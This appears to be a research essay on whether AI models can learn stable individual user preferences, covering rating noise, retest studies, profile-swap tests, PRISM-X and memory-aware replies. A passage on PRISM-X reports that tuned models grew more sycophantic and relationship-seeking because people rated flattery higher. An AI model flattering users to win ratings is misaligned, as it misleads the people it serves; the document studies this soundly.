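The amount of noise and private taste in a person's answers also depends on the question. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how dominant a stranger looked correlated at 0.62 with the same person's earlier ratings and at 0.37 with other people's. For ratings of gender, the figures were 0.87 and 0.79, which leaves little room for private taste. A developer can't measure noise for one kind of judgment and assume the result applies to another.

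### Responses that carry over to new replies

A user might give the same reply a high rating every month because it mentions their home town. That response lasts, but it predicts nothing about replies that don't mention the town. A profile needs responses that carry over, so the lasting part has to be split again:

c_ui = w_u × f_i + s_ui

The feature f_i is +1 if the reply is short and −1 if it is long. The weight w_u is the user's response to shortness, and s_ui is the rest of the user's lasting response to that particular reply.

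The modeller can separate the two by comparing ratings of different replies that share the feature. If users' leftovers for one short reply in March covary with their leftovers for another short reply in April, shortness could be the reason. The ratings come from different sessions so that a good mood on one day can't produce the same pattern. Suppose this covariance is 0.1 across users, and the lasting variance is 0.4 as before. Then 0.1 of that 0.4 comes from shortness, and the other 0.3 comes from particular replies or from features the modeller hasn't named.

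Only 0.1 of the variance supports an entry such as "prefers short replies". Someone who retested the same replies, found that 0.4 of the variance lasted, and counted all of it as support for that entry would overestimate the evidence fourfold.

### The magic barrier in recommender systems

Developers of recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have long suspected that noise in ratings limits how accurate their predictions can be, and they call this limit the magic barrier. *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) lists re-rating, in which users rate the same items again, as an existing way to deal with this noise.

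The barrier follows from the same split. Even a model that perfectly predicts every part of a user's rating except the noise will miss the next rating by the amount of the noise. The usual measure of error, root-mean-square error, is the square root of the average squared miss. With the variances from the example, it can't fall below √0.6, or about 0.77 points.

| What the model knows exactly | Lowest possible error |
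|---|---|
| General appeal and leniency | 1.00 |
| The same, plus each user's response to shortness | 0.95 |
| The same, plus every other lasting response | 0.77 |

A perfect profile of each user's taste for length would therefore reduce the error by only 5%. People can have individual preferences even when per-user methods bring only small gains, as those tested on PRISM did. Most of the differences between people may be noise or apply only to particular replies.

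*The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) adds that the barrier itself has a margin of error. The variation in people's ratings determines where the barrier lies, and collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of it more precise. Once a system's error is below the barrier, further reductions are pointless because they come from matching the noise in one set of ratings.

### What 68% retest agreement implies

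*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of choices between an assistant's replies. The main study compared replies written with and without access to the user's personal memories, and participants didn't consistently prefer either. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs of replies again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original preference | Same reply preferred again | Retest agreement | Highest possible accuracy |
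|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | Between 59% and 71% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | Between 74% and 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | Between 68% and 80% |

The last column is a calculation, not a result from the paper. It assumes the errors in the two sessions are independent. Let p be the probability that a user picks their more likely choice on a given occasion, so p is at least 0.5. The user makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible model always predicts the more likely choice and is right with probability p.

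If p is the same for every pair, 68% agreement requires p = 0.8, and no model could predict more than 80% of single choices. If p varies, the limit can be lower. For example, if users are certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, retest agreement is still 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%, but the best possible model is right only 68% of the time. Any other distribution of p that gives 68% agreement puts the highest possible accuracy between 68% and 80%. With d = 2p − 1, agreement is (1 + the average of d²)/2 and the highest accuracy is (1 + the average of d)/2. Because d lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of that average. Here the average of d² is 0.36, so the average of d is between 0.36 and 0.6.

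Retest agreement is therefore the lowest the limit can be, and a model may be able to exceed it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences and describes this as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. That is true, but the model could be almost at the limit or about 12 points below it.

These figures are rough because they come from ten people and 75 comparisons. Even if all 75 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall agreement would run from about 57% to 78%, and comparisons by the same person probably aren't independent. The upper end of the limit could then be anywhere from 68% to 87%. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and the published rates don't separate changes to that answer from reversals.

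Independence is an assumption, and it fails if participants remembered their earlier choices and repeated them. In that case, 68% overstates how consistent their judgments were. If some participants had good reasons to change their minds within three days, a model given those reasons could exceed the limit. Information about circumstances could help in the same way. For example, if a user picks the short reply on a phone and the long one at a desk, a model that has data on the device can perfectly predict choices that would otherwise look like noise.

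### Moral judgments asked up to ten times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give consistent answers about life and death by asking them which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 cases, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their features shuffled. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

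In the second study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the three easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time in the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated case. In earlier work the researchers cite, 8% to 20% of participants changed their judgment on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants could go back when asked to confirm each choice, but did so in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases. They also took longer to give unusual answers than usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. They were least consistent when their own priorities made the two patients nearly equal. This is a problem for anyone designing questions, because close cases reveal the most about how a person weighs one consideration against another but also get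 the least repeatable answers.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the memory study's lower figure of 68%, because Boerstler and colleagues counted how often people gave their own most frequent answer. On that measure, even someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would score about 62% on average. If a person gives their usual answer 87% of the time, then for any two occasions they will give the same answer on both about 77% of the time.

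### Unstable answers and unstable decision models

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average. Each had 60 pairs of kidney patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Six cases came back twice in every session, again in shuffled form.

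On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent in the two cases where one patient was better on seven of the eight features. They changed their answers more often when the features favored different patients, when they had taken longer to decide, and when they relied on many features.

The moral judgments had a noise rate of 20%, about the same as the choices between an assistant's replies. Someone who departs from their usual answer one time in five will give the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time.

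Keswani and colleagues also asked whether people changed how they decided. They fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session, had the models predict 10,000 random cases, and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models from two sessions agree on 80% of cases, and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

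Changes in a person's answers don't always match changes in their model. A woman may weigh waiting time against dependents the same way every week but waver whenever the two balance out, so her answers to close cases change even though her model doesn't. A man's main concern may shift from waiting time to dependents, but a simple retest will miss this change in his model if both concerns favour the same patients in all six repeated cases.

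The researchers split participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Group | People | What their fitted models did over time |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
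| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | Used the most features and changed their weights the most |

An AI model trained on one person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often, on average, for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. When the researchers trained such models on a single session, errors for the least stable group increased over later choices in three of four tests. A single model trained on everyone's choices had a smaller gap, 5 points, but did worse than the individual models in all four tests. On PRISM, by contrast, models of individuals barely beat a shared one. Keswani and colleagues had at least three sessions of 60 choices from each person, and they knew in advance which eight features could matter. But their pooled model was also of a different type, so the comparison isn't clean.

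Unstable answers and unstable models are harder to separate than the table suggests. Noisy answers make the fitted models differ between sessions even if the person's priorities never change. Boerstler and colleagues measured part of this effect by fitting models to an imaginary participant who followed one fixed rule perfectly. Models from different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of cases, compared with 79.6% for real people in the second study, so over half of the apparent instability came from fitting a model to about 60 choices. Keswani and colleagues measured changing weights by adding up the squared changes from session to session. This total can only increase, even for someone whose weights vary randomly around a fixed value. Some of the 153 people in the least stable group may have had constant priorities but very noisy answers.

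### Reflection or fatigue

A different problem is that, over the sessions, the people with stable answers came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They may have thought about kidney patients for hours and concluded that, say, years of life gained matter most, or they may have got tired of comparing eight numbers and started looking at only one.

Both explanations predict the same choices. Under the first, an AI system should follow the later choices, because they express a better-considered view, while under the second it should follow the earlier ones, made when the person was still reading everything. Keswani and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamental limitation of learning from choices, and that systems need to collect people's reasons as well. This is a practical example of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

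Unstable answers are no easier to interpret. A participant whose answers keep changing may not have formed a view yet, so more cases could help. Another may believe that each patient deserves fresh thought and not see consistency as a virtue here. A third may be answering carelessly.

A developer can gather some evidence without asking users for their reasons. If a user's choices narrow towards the end of each session and widen again at the start of the next, fatigue is likely. If the narrower pattern persists after a week's rest, fatigue is less likely, although habit remains possible. The reasons users give aren't a perfect check either. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature influenced them. The gap between their ratings and the fitted models was largest among people with stable answers, who named more features than they seemed to use, though the differences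 between groups were only borderline statistically significant.

### Why broad values look more stable

Research on general values is more reassuring. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed questionnaires that measure how much people care about broad values such as security, achievement and benevolence. Studies that follow people over years generally find that those who rank high on a value at the start tend to rank high later.

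Part of this stability comes from averaging, because such a questionnaire measures each value with several questions. If answers to one question correlate at 0.5 between two occasions, and the questions measure the same thing with independent noise, the average of four answers will correlate at 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8, even though the answers to each question are no more consistent. The same averaging would help an assistant that bases a profile entry on many choices.

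The studies also compare people with each other, so a correlation between occasions can be high even if everyone has moved in the same direction. The correlation doesn't measure how often one person would reverse a particular decision. Someone can care about both fairness and benevolence for forty years and still waver over which patient should get a kidney, so a user who reverses a few close decisions hasn't necessarily lost a value.

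### A protocol for asking again

#### How many questions to repeat

Most questions should be new if the aim is to learn a general preference. Suppose a developer can ask a user for 20 ratings to estimate how shortness affects them. As in the earlier example, the variance is 0.3 for the user's lasting reactions to particular replies and 0.6 for noise. Rating 20 different replies once each gives an error variance of (0.3 + 0.6)/20 = 0.045. Rating 10 replies twice each gives 0.3/10 + 0.6/20 = 0.060, which is a third larger.

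A developer needs repeats to measure the noise itself, but can spread them across many users. Estimating an agreement rate near 68% to within 5 points either way takes about 330 repeated pairs, over four times as many as in the memory study. Seventy users who each repeat five pairs would supply enough if pairs from the same user were roughly independent, but more users would be safer.

Repeating twenty pairs with a single user measures how often they give the same answer twice, but only to within about 20 percentage points. That is enough to recognise someone who chooses at random, who has less than a 1% chance of matching their earlier answers on 16 or more pairs. A user whose true rate of agreement is 90% would do so about 96% of the time.

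When a decision matters a lot, the assistant can ask the user the same question several times and take the majority answer. The table shows how often the majority matches the choice the user is more likely to make, assuming the noise in each answer is independent.

| Chance of the more likely choice each time | Asked once | Asked three times | Asked five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
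| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |

Asking again helps little with a user in the bottom row, who has at most a slight preference. The profile should record that the preference is slight or absent, instead of whichever reply happened to be most common.

#### How long to wait

The interval before asking again should be long enough for the user to forget the first answer and short enough that their preferences probably haven't changed. Hönekopp waited a week, as did Leder and colleagues, and that is a reasonable default. Three days may be too short for the user to forget a memorable reply.

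Asking again after both a short and a long interval helps separate noise from change. If a user's answers match their original ones 80% of the time after a week and still 80% after three months, the disagreement is probably noise. If the match has fallen to 60% after three months, something has changed, and the developer should look for new circumstances or a change of mind. The one-week test should use the same device and type of task, so that the effects of context aren't mistaken for noise.

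#### How to hide the repetition

The second round should reuse the same stored replies, because generating them again would give the user a new pair to judge. It should also swap the replies' positions, omit the earlier choice and mix the repeats with new pairs. In Keswani and colleagues' sessions, 12 of the 60 cases were repeats. A reply with a striking joke is easier to remember than a kidney patient described by eight numbers, so developers should avoid distinctive pairs and ask at the end whether the user recognised any.

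The developer should tell users at the start that some questions may be repeated, but not which ones. It is better to ask for reasons only in the last round, because someone who has defended a choice may stick to it to stay consistent. The developer can then show the user the pairs on which their answer changed, and ask which choice they stand by and why they answered differently.

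## Checking that the profile describes this user and not people in general

A user may give the same answers for months and still want only what nearly everybody wants. A profile such as "prefers clear, accurate replies" will predict many of that user's choices and about as many of a stranger's. To check whether a profile describes one person, a developer has to compare it with other ways of predicting the same choices.

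### Three predictions of the same choices

To test the profile, the developer takes some of the user's choices that were not used to fit it and predicts them three times: with the user's own profile, with another user's profile, and with a shared model that has no profile. If the profile captures something individual and useful, the first set of predictions should be the most accurate.

A profile that beats only a shared model, or only another user's profile, may not describe this user. It may beat a weak shared model because it contains general advice that the model lacked, in which case another user's profile would help just as much. Sorensen and colleagues' toxicity ratings give reason for caution, since profiles picked from a set of eight were better at predicting raters' answers than profiles written for each rater. A profile may beat another user's because the wrong profile misleads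 the model, even if the right one is no better than having no profile.

| Own profile | Another user's profile | Shared model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 65% | The profile contains something individual and useful |
| 70% | 70% | 65% | The profile helps, but with general information |
| 65% | 58% | 65% | The wrong profile does harm, and the right one adds nothing |
| 62% | 58% | 65% | There may be something individual in the profile, but too much noise to use it |

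Developers can rarely run this test on a single user. Suppose the user's own profile correctly predicts 9% of choices that the shared model gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 6%. The profile's true lead is 3 percentage points, but an estimate from 15 held-out choices has a standard error of about 10 points. Reducing that to 1 point takes roughly 1,500 choices. The test is therefore usually used to check a method across many users, and a method that passes can still produce a bad profile for some of them.

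### Choosing a fair comparison

The test is too easy if the other user is a random stranger. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from a user's history. They then changed only the history.

| History supplied | Correct categories |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
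| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, same model | 74.5% |
| None, separate model trained without histories | 77.1% |

The user's own history beat a random user's by 10.1 points but beat the model trained without histories by only 2.3, so most of the 10.1-point gap was damage from the wrong history rather than personalisation. Topic explains much of that damage, because a random user's articles tend to be about other topics. When the researchers supplied only the category labels of the six articles, the gap between own and random histories was still 86% as large.

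The choice of shared model also affects how much a user's history appears to help. A model trained with histories scored 4.8 points lower when the history was hidden, about twice the gain from history when compared with a model trained without it.

For users the model hadn't seen in training, using their own history beat using a similar user's by 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. Sorting news is very different from judging replies, so these numbers won't carry over to an assistant, but one could easily make the same mistake there of taking a group's preferences for one user's. A programmer's profile will probably be better than a poet's at predicting which coding answer a programmer prefers, even if all programmers want the same thing.

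Coarse profiles can also fail to tell a user apart from similar people. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes each user of a Chinese AI assistant by seven facets, including age group, region, schooling and the price of their device. Such a profile may well fit the user better than the profile of someone from a different group. But two well-educated city dwellers with expensive phones can get identical profiles and want quite different replies, so a user's profile should be compared with that of someone from the same group.

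### Why training accuracy misleads

A model can score almost perfectly on the choices it was fitted to without having learned anything that applies beyond them. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted LoRe, which gives each user a few weights on shared reward directions, to the choices of 200 English-speaking users. These users came from Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The median user had 225 preference pairs.

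LoRe reproduced 99.5% of the choices in its training data and predicted 61% of new ones. The ready-made reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64% of them with no further training, so the fitting made predictions worse.

LoRe stores only a few weights per user, but the shared directions are large. Each contains 4,096 numbers, so eight directions contain 32,768, which is more than the roughly 27,000 pairs available for training. A model with that many parameters can memorise individual past choices. With a single direction, LoRe nearly matched the ready-made reward model, and it fell behind as the number of directions grew.

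Even held-out accuracy can mislead when the training and test data share a flaw. LoRe's released code stored each chosen reply as ordinary text but each rejected reply as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could identify the chosen reply by its lack of brackets. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies the same way, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the ready-made reward model. They report that LoRe's developers, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy with their published figures to this bug.

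Swapping profiles between users would have exposed the problem. The brackets marked the rejected reply for every user, so another user's weights would have predicted a user's choices as well as that user's own weights did.

### Splitting the shared part from the individual part

Eldagla and colleagues' own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, divides each user's weights into two parts:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

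As in LoRe, e(x, y) is the embedding of a prompt and reply, and V holds the shared reward directions. The weights w̄ are the same for everybody, and δ_u is the difference between user u's weights and w̄. Suppose people in general give shortness a weight of −0.3, while the user with the ten pairs gives it 0.8. Then, for shortness, w̄ is −0.3 and δ_u is 1.1, and a model without δ_u would wrongly predict that this user prefers longer replies.

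The method fits both parts together, with a penalty that discourages large rewards:

λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × (average over users of ‖Vδ_u‖²)

A larger λ_δ pulls every user closer to the population. Unlike LoRe, the method allows negative weights, so the same feature can raise the reward for one user and lower it for another. After fitting, setting every user's individual part δ_u to zero leaves only the shared model, and the change in accuracy measures how much the individual parts contributed.

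On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues detected no benefit from the individual parts. Removing them changed held-out accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same at nine penalty strengths, including zero, so the penalty doesn't explain it. The individual parts also brought no gain among the 37 users with at least 250 pairs, so more data per person didn't help.

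The method's predictions were still about 3 points better than the ready-made reward model's, and all of the improvement came from the shared part. Eldagla and colleagues also split 941 users into two halves and fitted each separately. The shared direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for the other half's own direction.

New users did slightly worse when the model tried to adapt to them. Eldagla and colleagues froze the shared part, fitted δ_u for each of 60 people it had never seen, and compared the result with simply using the shared part:

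| Pairs from the new user | Shared part only | With the user's own term | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Each loss is about as large as its margin of error, so the losses are weak evidence that adapting does harm. They are better evidence that adapting to five or ten choices doesn't help in this setting.

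The researchers compared each person's own direction with a randomly chosen participant's for all 1,029 participants in PRISM's published training split. The difference in accuracy was approximately zero.

The shared part was difficult to interpret. On Community Alignment, it aligned with concepts such as confidence, helpfulness and fluency, and word count alone predicted only 50.8% of choices. But the researchers found each concept's direction by having a language model write contrasting example texts, and the direction depended on which model wrote them. For repetition, texts from two models gave opposite directions. A developer who labels a user's preferences this way could get the label backwards.

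### Can the method find a preference that is really there?

Finding no individual preferences means little if the method couldn't have found them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested it on preferences they had planted.

The study began with 60 invented users, each with likes and dislikes on ten features of style and content. All 60 judged the same pool of 1,200 replies, so that a shared model could not succeed by recognising replies written specially for each user. In 37% of the distinct pairs, one user preferred the first reply and another preferred the second, so no shared model could be right about both users.

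In one run, a single direction shared by all users predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction predicted their choices more accurately than another user's direction did, by 40 percentage points. Even so, the method matched only about half of the users to the right planted direction.

The other control used PRISM's real replies. For each pair, the researchers removed any difference along one chosen direction and added an artificial difference, so that half the users appeared to prefer more of it and half less. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial difference to 83% with it. A user's own direction predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a shared direction.

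PRISM's small histories are therefore big enough to reveal some individual preferences, but the planted preference was very strong. It was half as large as the typical distance between two replies' embeddings. If that distance were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the share along any one direction would typically be 1/64 of the total, so the planted preference was about 32 times that size. The reported strengths jump from zero to this level, so we can't tell how much weaker a preference could be before the method missed it.

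The method also covers only preferences that a linear direction can represent in the embeddings of one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. That model was trained to predict what people in general prefer, so its embeddings may leave out details that people disagree about. Eldagla and colleagues say their results don't rule out weaker preferences or ones encoded differently.

### When PRISM's participants came back

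PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The researchers told the models to keep replies under 50 words to reduce the effect of length on the ratings. PRISM is therefore a poor source for identifying users who strongly dislike long answers.

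For PRISM-X, the blind follow-up with 530 of these people, Kirk and colleagues used the old ratings to build two models. One was an 8-billion-parameter model tuned on everyone's choices. The other used P-DPO, which also learns an embedding for each person. The participants talked to both of these, to the original model, and to one with a description of them in its prompt.

| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating compared with the original model, out of 100 |
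|---|---|---|
| Tuned with an embedding for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the participant in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three-quarters of the gain in ratings came from tuning on everyone's choices. Individual embeddings added a statistically significant 1.46 points. After full conversations, however, the two tuned models didn't differ detectably in how often participants ranked them first. Participants would have paid about 10 cents a week more for the individual version, but this difference was just short of significance.

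The descriptions did badly partly because they led to shorter replies. Kirk and colleagues also used small models and didn't optimise the prompts, so this result is weak evidence about the memory features of leading assistants.

PRISM-X compared personal models with a shared one, but no participant talked to a model carrying someone else's embedding. Some of the personal models' small lead could therefore have come from general information that any participant's embedding would have supplied. Swapping embeddings between participants would have been an easy way to test this. The ratings were two years old, though, so any advantage that was specific to the individual must have come from preferences that lasted.

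#### Tuning also made the models more flattering

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two models tuned on PRISM scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) than the models not tuned on it, and 0.63 points higher on seeking a relationship with the user. Participants gave higher ratings to replies that showed more of either trait. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher.

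Both tuned models changed in this way, so the individual embeddings can't be the main cause. People in general rated flattering replies higher, and the models learned to flatter more. A profile based on short-term ratings may record this general tendency as one user's preference for a supportive tone. The three-way test would show that the preference isn't distinctive, but it couldn't show whether the user approves of being flattered.

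### Simulated users and real ones

Much of the evidence for personalisation comes from using language models to simulate users. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant, giving it the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and how an AI should behave.

The simulated users predicted averages well. Their overall scores for the four models correlated at 0.98 or more with those from real people. But when GPT-4o read a participant's four conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held the conversations itself, the figure was 32%. Both results are far below the 69% of the time that participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite, though that figure measures consistency between two formats in the same sitting, not on a retest.

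Some of the errors were unrelated to the participants. When GPT-4o simulated the users, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position best 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for people. The simulated users also avoided some political topics that real people raised, such as abortion, and wrote polished messages, while people wrote fragments.

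A simulation can therefore identify which of two models is better on average while being wrong about most individuals. This makes it especially unsuitable for testing personalisation, which aims to suit each individual.

### Replies built to fit one user's criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of replies, each pair for a different user. The two replies in a pair are supposed to differ only in how well they suit that user. The pairs are based on a dataset of people's questions, each with a list of points that the person wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that covered these points and another that avoided them. For example, one question was about a problem at work, and one of the points was communication with a supervisor. The first reply encouraged a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the second stuck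 to technical matters.

Without any information about the user, the best model picked the intended reply 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. With the rubrics, it did so 98% to 99% of the time. The benchmark was designed to measure personal preferences, but general preferences took a model about halfway from guessing to a perfect score. A score of 75% on it is therefore no evidence that a model knows anything about the user.

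The paired replies also differ in quality and style, which was not intended. Human annotators rated the rejected replies 0.3 to 0.7 points (out of 5) lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A simple classifier using only stylistic features, such as sentence length, picked the intended reply up to 65% of the time. Each rubric also applies to a single question, so it describes what someone needed on that occasion and may not reflect lasting standards.

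Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model with and without a user's history. The history improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons when the underlying model had 8 billion parameters, but in only 5 of 15 when it had 3 billion. Existing reward models did better when another model first turned the history into likely rubrics than when they received the history directly. The benchmark has no condition with a different user's history, so even the improvements may not depend on whose history the model was given.

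### When people judge the whole process

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had language models extract facts and preferences from real conversations, choose the relevant ones for a new prompt, and write a reply that used them. Three people judged the results at each stage.

The models overgeneralised from small clues, which accounted for over half of the doubtful entries. In one case, a request for a translation led to the entry "is learning French". When choosing which entries were relevant to a new prompt, each person marked about 20%, while the models marked 40% to 60%.

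In the last stage, the models received only entries that most of the judges had considered relevant. Even so, the judges found 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than a generic one. Some of the AI judges gave higher scores to replies that mentioned something about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but people showed little sign of preferring these replies. An AI judge may therefore score a personalised reply higher when the user would see no improvement.

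Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict the human ratings, and the predictions correlated with those ratings at about 0.3. The judges' ratings correlated at only 0.325 with each other, so a further judge who agreed with them to the same degree would correlate with their average at roughly 0.44. The reward models fell short of that, but by less than the 0.3 alone suggests.

The judges were reading other people's conversations. They could say whether a reply looked well suited to the user, but the study can't show whether the user would have liked it. Its results are strong evidence of careless inference but weaker evidence about how satisfied real users are.

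### What could reconcile the results

Volunteers preferred personalised replies from PReF and FSPO to ordinary ones about two-thirds of the time. But neither study included the three-way test, so the training may mostly have taught the models what people in general like, which would make these results compatible with Eldagla and colleagues' findings.

Results that isolate what is specific to one user are harder to dismiss. Meta Reward Modeling beat a shared model on real choices, but by no more than a point. In the kidney experiment, models of individuals clearly beat a pooled model, but the comparison wasn't clean. The gains in simulation were much larger, probably because the invented users had fixed, conflicting preferences. Several other factors could also explain the differences between results.

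#### Real differences can add little accuracy

Suppose a shared model predicts 65% of choices. If preferences follow a bell curve, the model explains about 21% of the variation in how strongly people favour one reply over another. Adding each person's taste to the model would raise accuracy to 67% if taste explains another 5% of the variation, and to 65.4% if it explains another 1%. These figures assume perfect knowledge of each person's taste. Estimating taste from a few noisy choices lowers accuracy, and the loss can easily exceed half a percentage point.

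Longer histories should help with this, yet Community Alignment users with more than 250 pairs gained nothing. The content of the history may matter more than its length. In Romanova and colleagues' experiment, showing a model the user's own history raised accuracy by 9.7 points over the same model without it when the history included an article in the right category, but brought no improvement when it didn't. Similarly, 250 choices about recipes and homework may reveal little about how someone wants to hear bad news.

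#### Some tasks divide people more than others

The kidney cases varied eight known features, and sensible people disagree about how to weigh them. But two chatbot replies may differ in hundreds of small ways, and one reply is often simply better. A developer looking for individual preferences should use pairs of equally good replies that split users roughly evenly. PRISM's short replies gave participants less to disagree about than an assistant's normal answers would.

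#### Preferences may not follow a straight line

Suppose a user likes replies of about 80 words. They prefer 80 words to 20, which requires a positive weight on length, and 80 words to 200, which requires a negative one. No single weight fits both choices. A single weight also fails if a user wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions. A linear method can use features that capture such patterns if the embedding contains them, but it can't create them.

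More flexible methods could in principle detect individual differences that linear ones miss, but so far they haven't found much more in PRISM. Variational preference learning, which isn't restricted to linear relationships, did no better than a shared model there, and P-DPO's individual embeddings brought only small gains in PRISM-X. It would be worth testing these methods on richer data before concluding that there is little to find.

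### If the profile shows no lead

A developer whose profiles don't beat both alternatives can use the shared model and keep anything that users have explicitly requested. A request for metric units is worth following even if it is common and doesn't improve predictions across thousands of people. Stated preferences can also last. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences, although nearly half made small edits.

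Participants were also more comfortable with methods that rely on users' explicit preferences or ratings, which they rated 74.2 for acceptability on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Methods that infer preferences from things like demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5. Participants considered chat history useful, but felt that drawing on it left them with less control.

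## Applying a profile, asking the user and revising it

Over-personalisation means using knowledge about a user in a way that makes the answer worse for them. This can happen even when the profile is accurate. For example, a vegetarian who wants a tax form explained doesn't benefit from a mention of their diet, and someone who likes short replies may need a long one about a medicine.

### Replies with and without memory

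The most direct evidence comes from people who judged answers to their own questions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants had ChatGPT draft a profile of them from their past conversations. They could correct the draft and added recent events from their lives. One of three models then answered each of their old queries twice, once with nine retrieved memories and once with none.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the reply with memory | Preferred the reply without | About the same |
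|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The gaps in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In the last row, people fairly clearly preferred to do without. Participants had checked their own profiles, so wrong memories probably explain little of that preference.

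The averages combine models with very different results. Under the middle instruction, participants preferred the reply without memory in 59.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's pairs and the reply with memory in 30.7%. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, they preferred the reply with memory more often, by 9 and 12 percentage points respectively.

These numbers don't show how often memory helps in everyday use. An automatic evaluator ranked 100 candidate pairs per participant, and the researchers kept the 15 where memory changed the answer most. For many ordinary questions, the two replies would hardly differ.

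In the 291 pairs on which participants had a strong preference, the reply with memory did better when the memories were relevant to the query and supported the reply's assumptions. It did worse when it assumed more about the person than the query established. But headings and length predicted the choice more strongly than any of these factors, so layout explains some of the apparent preference for or against memory.

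Automatic judges chose the reply with memory much more often than the participants did. On the same 291 pairs, participants chose it 45.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 67.2%, and a ready-made reward model 81.1%. GPT-5.2 agreed with the participants on about 58% of pairs and the reward model on about 53%, while always choosing the reply without memory would have matched them on 55%. A developer who tuned an assistant on such judgments would get more personalisation than users want.

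### A true preference in the wrong situation

A user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee might ask an assistant what to order at a market counter. The assistant should suggest a pour-over if the user has enough credit on their wristband. If the credit covers only the self-serve urn, the user's preference hasn't changed, but it no longer helps with the order.

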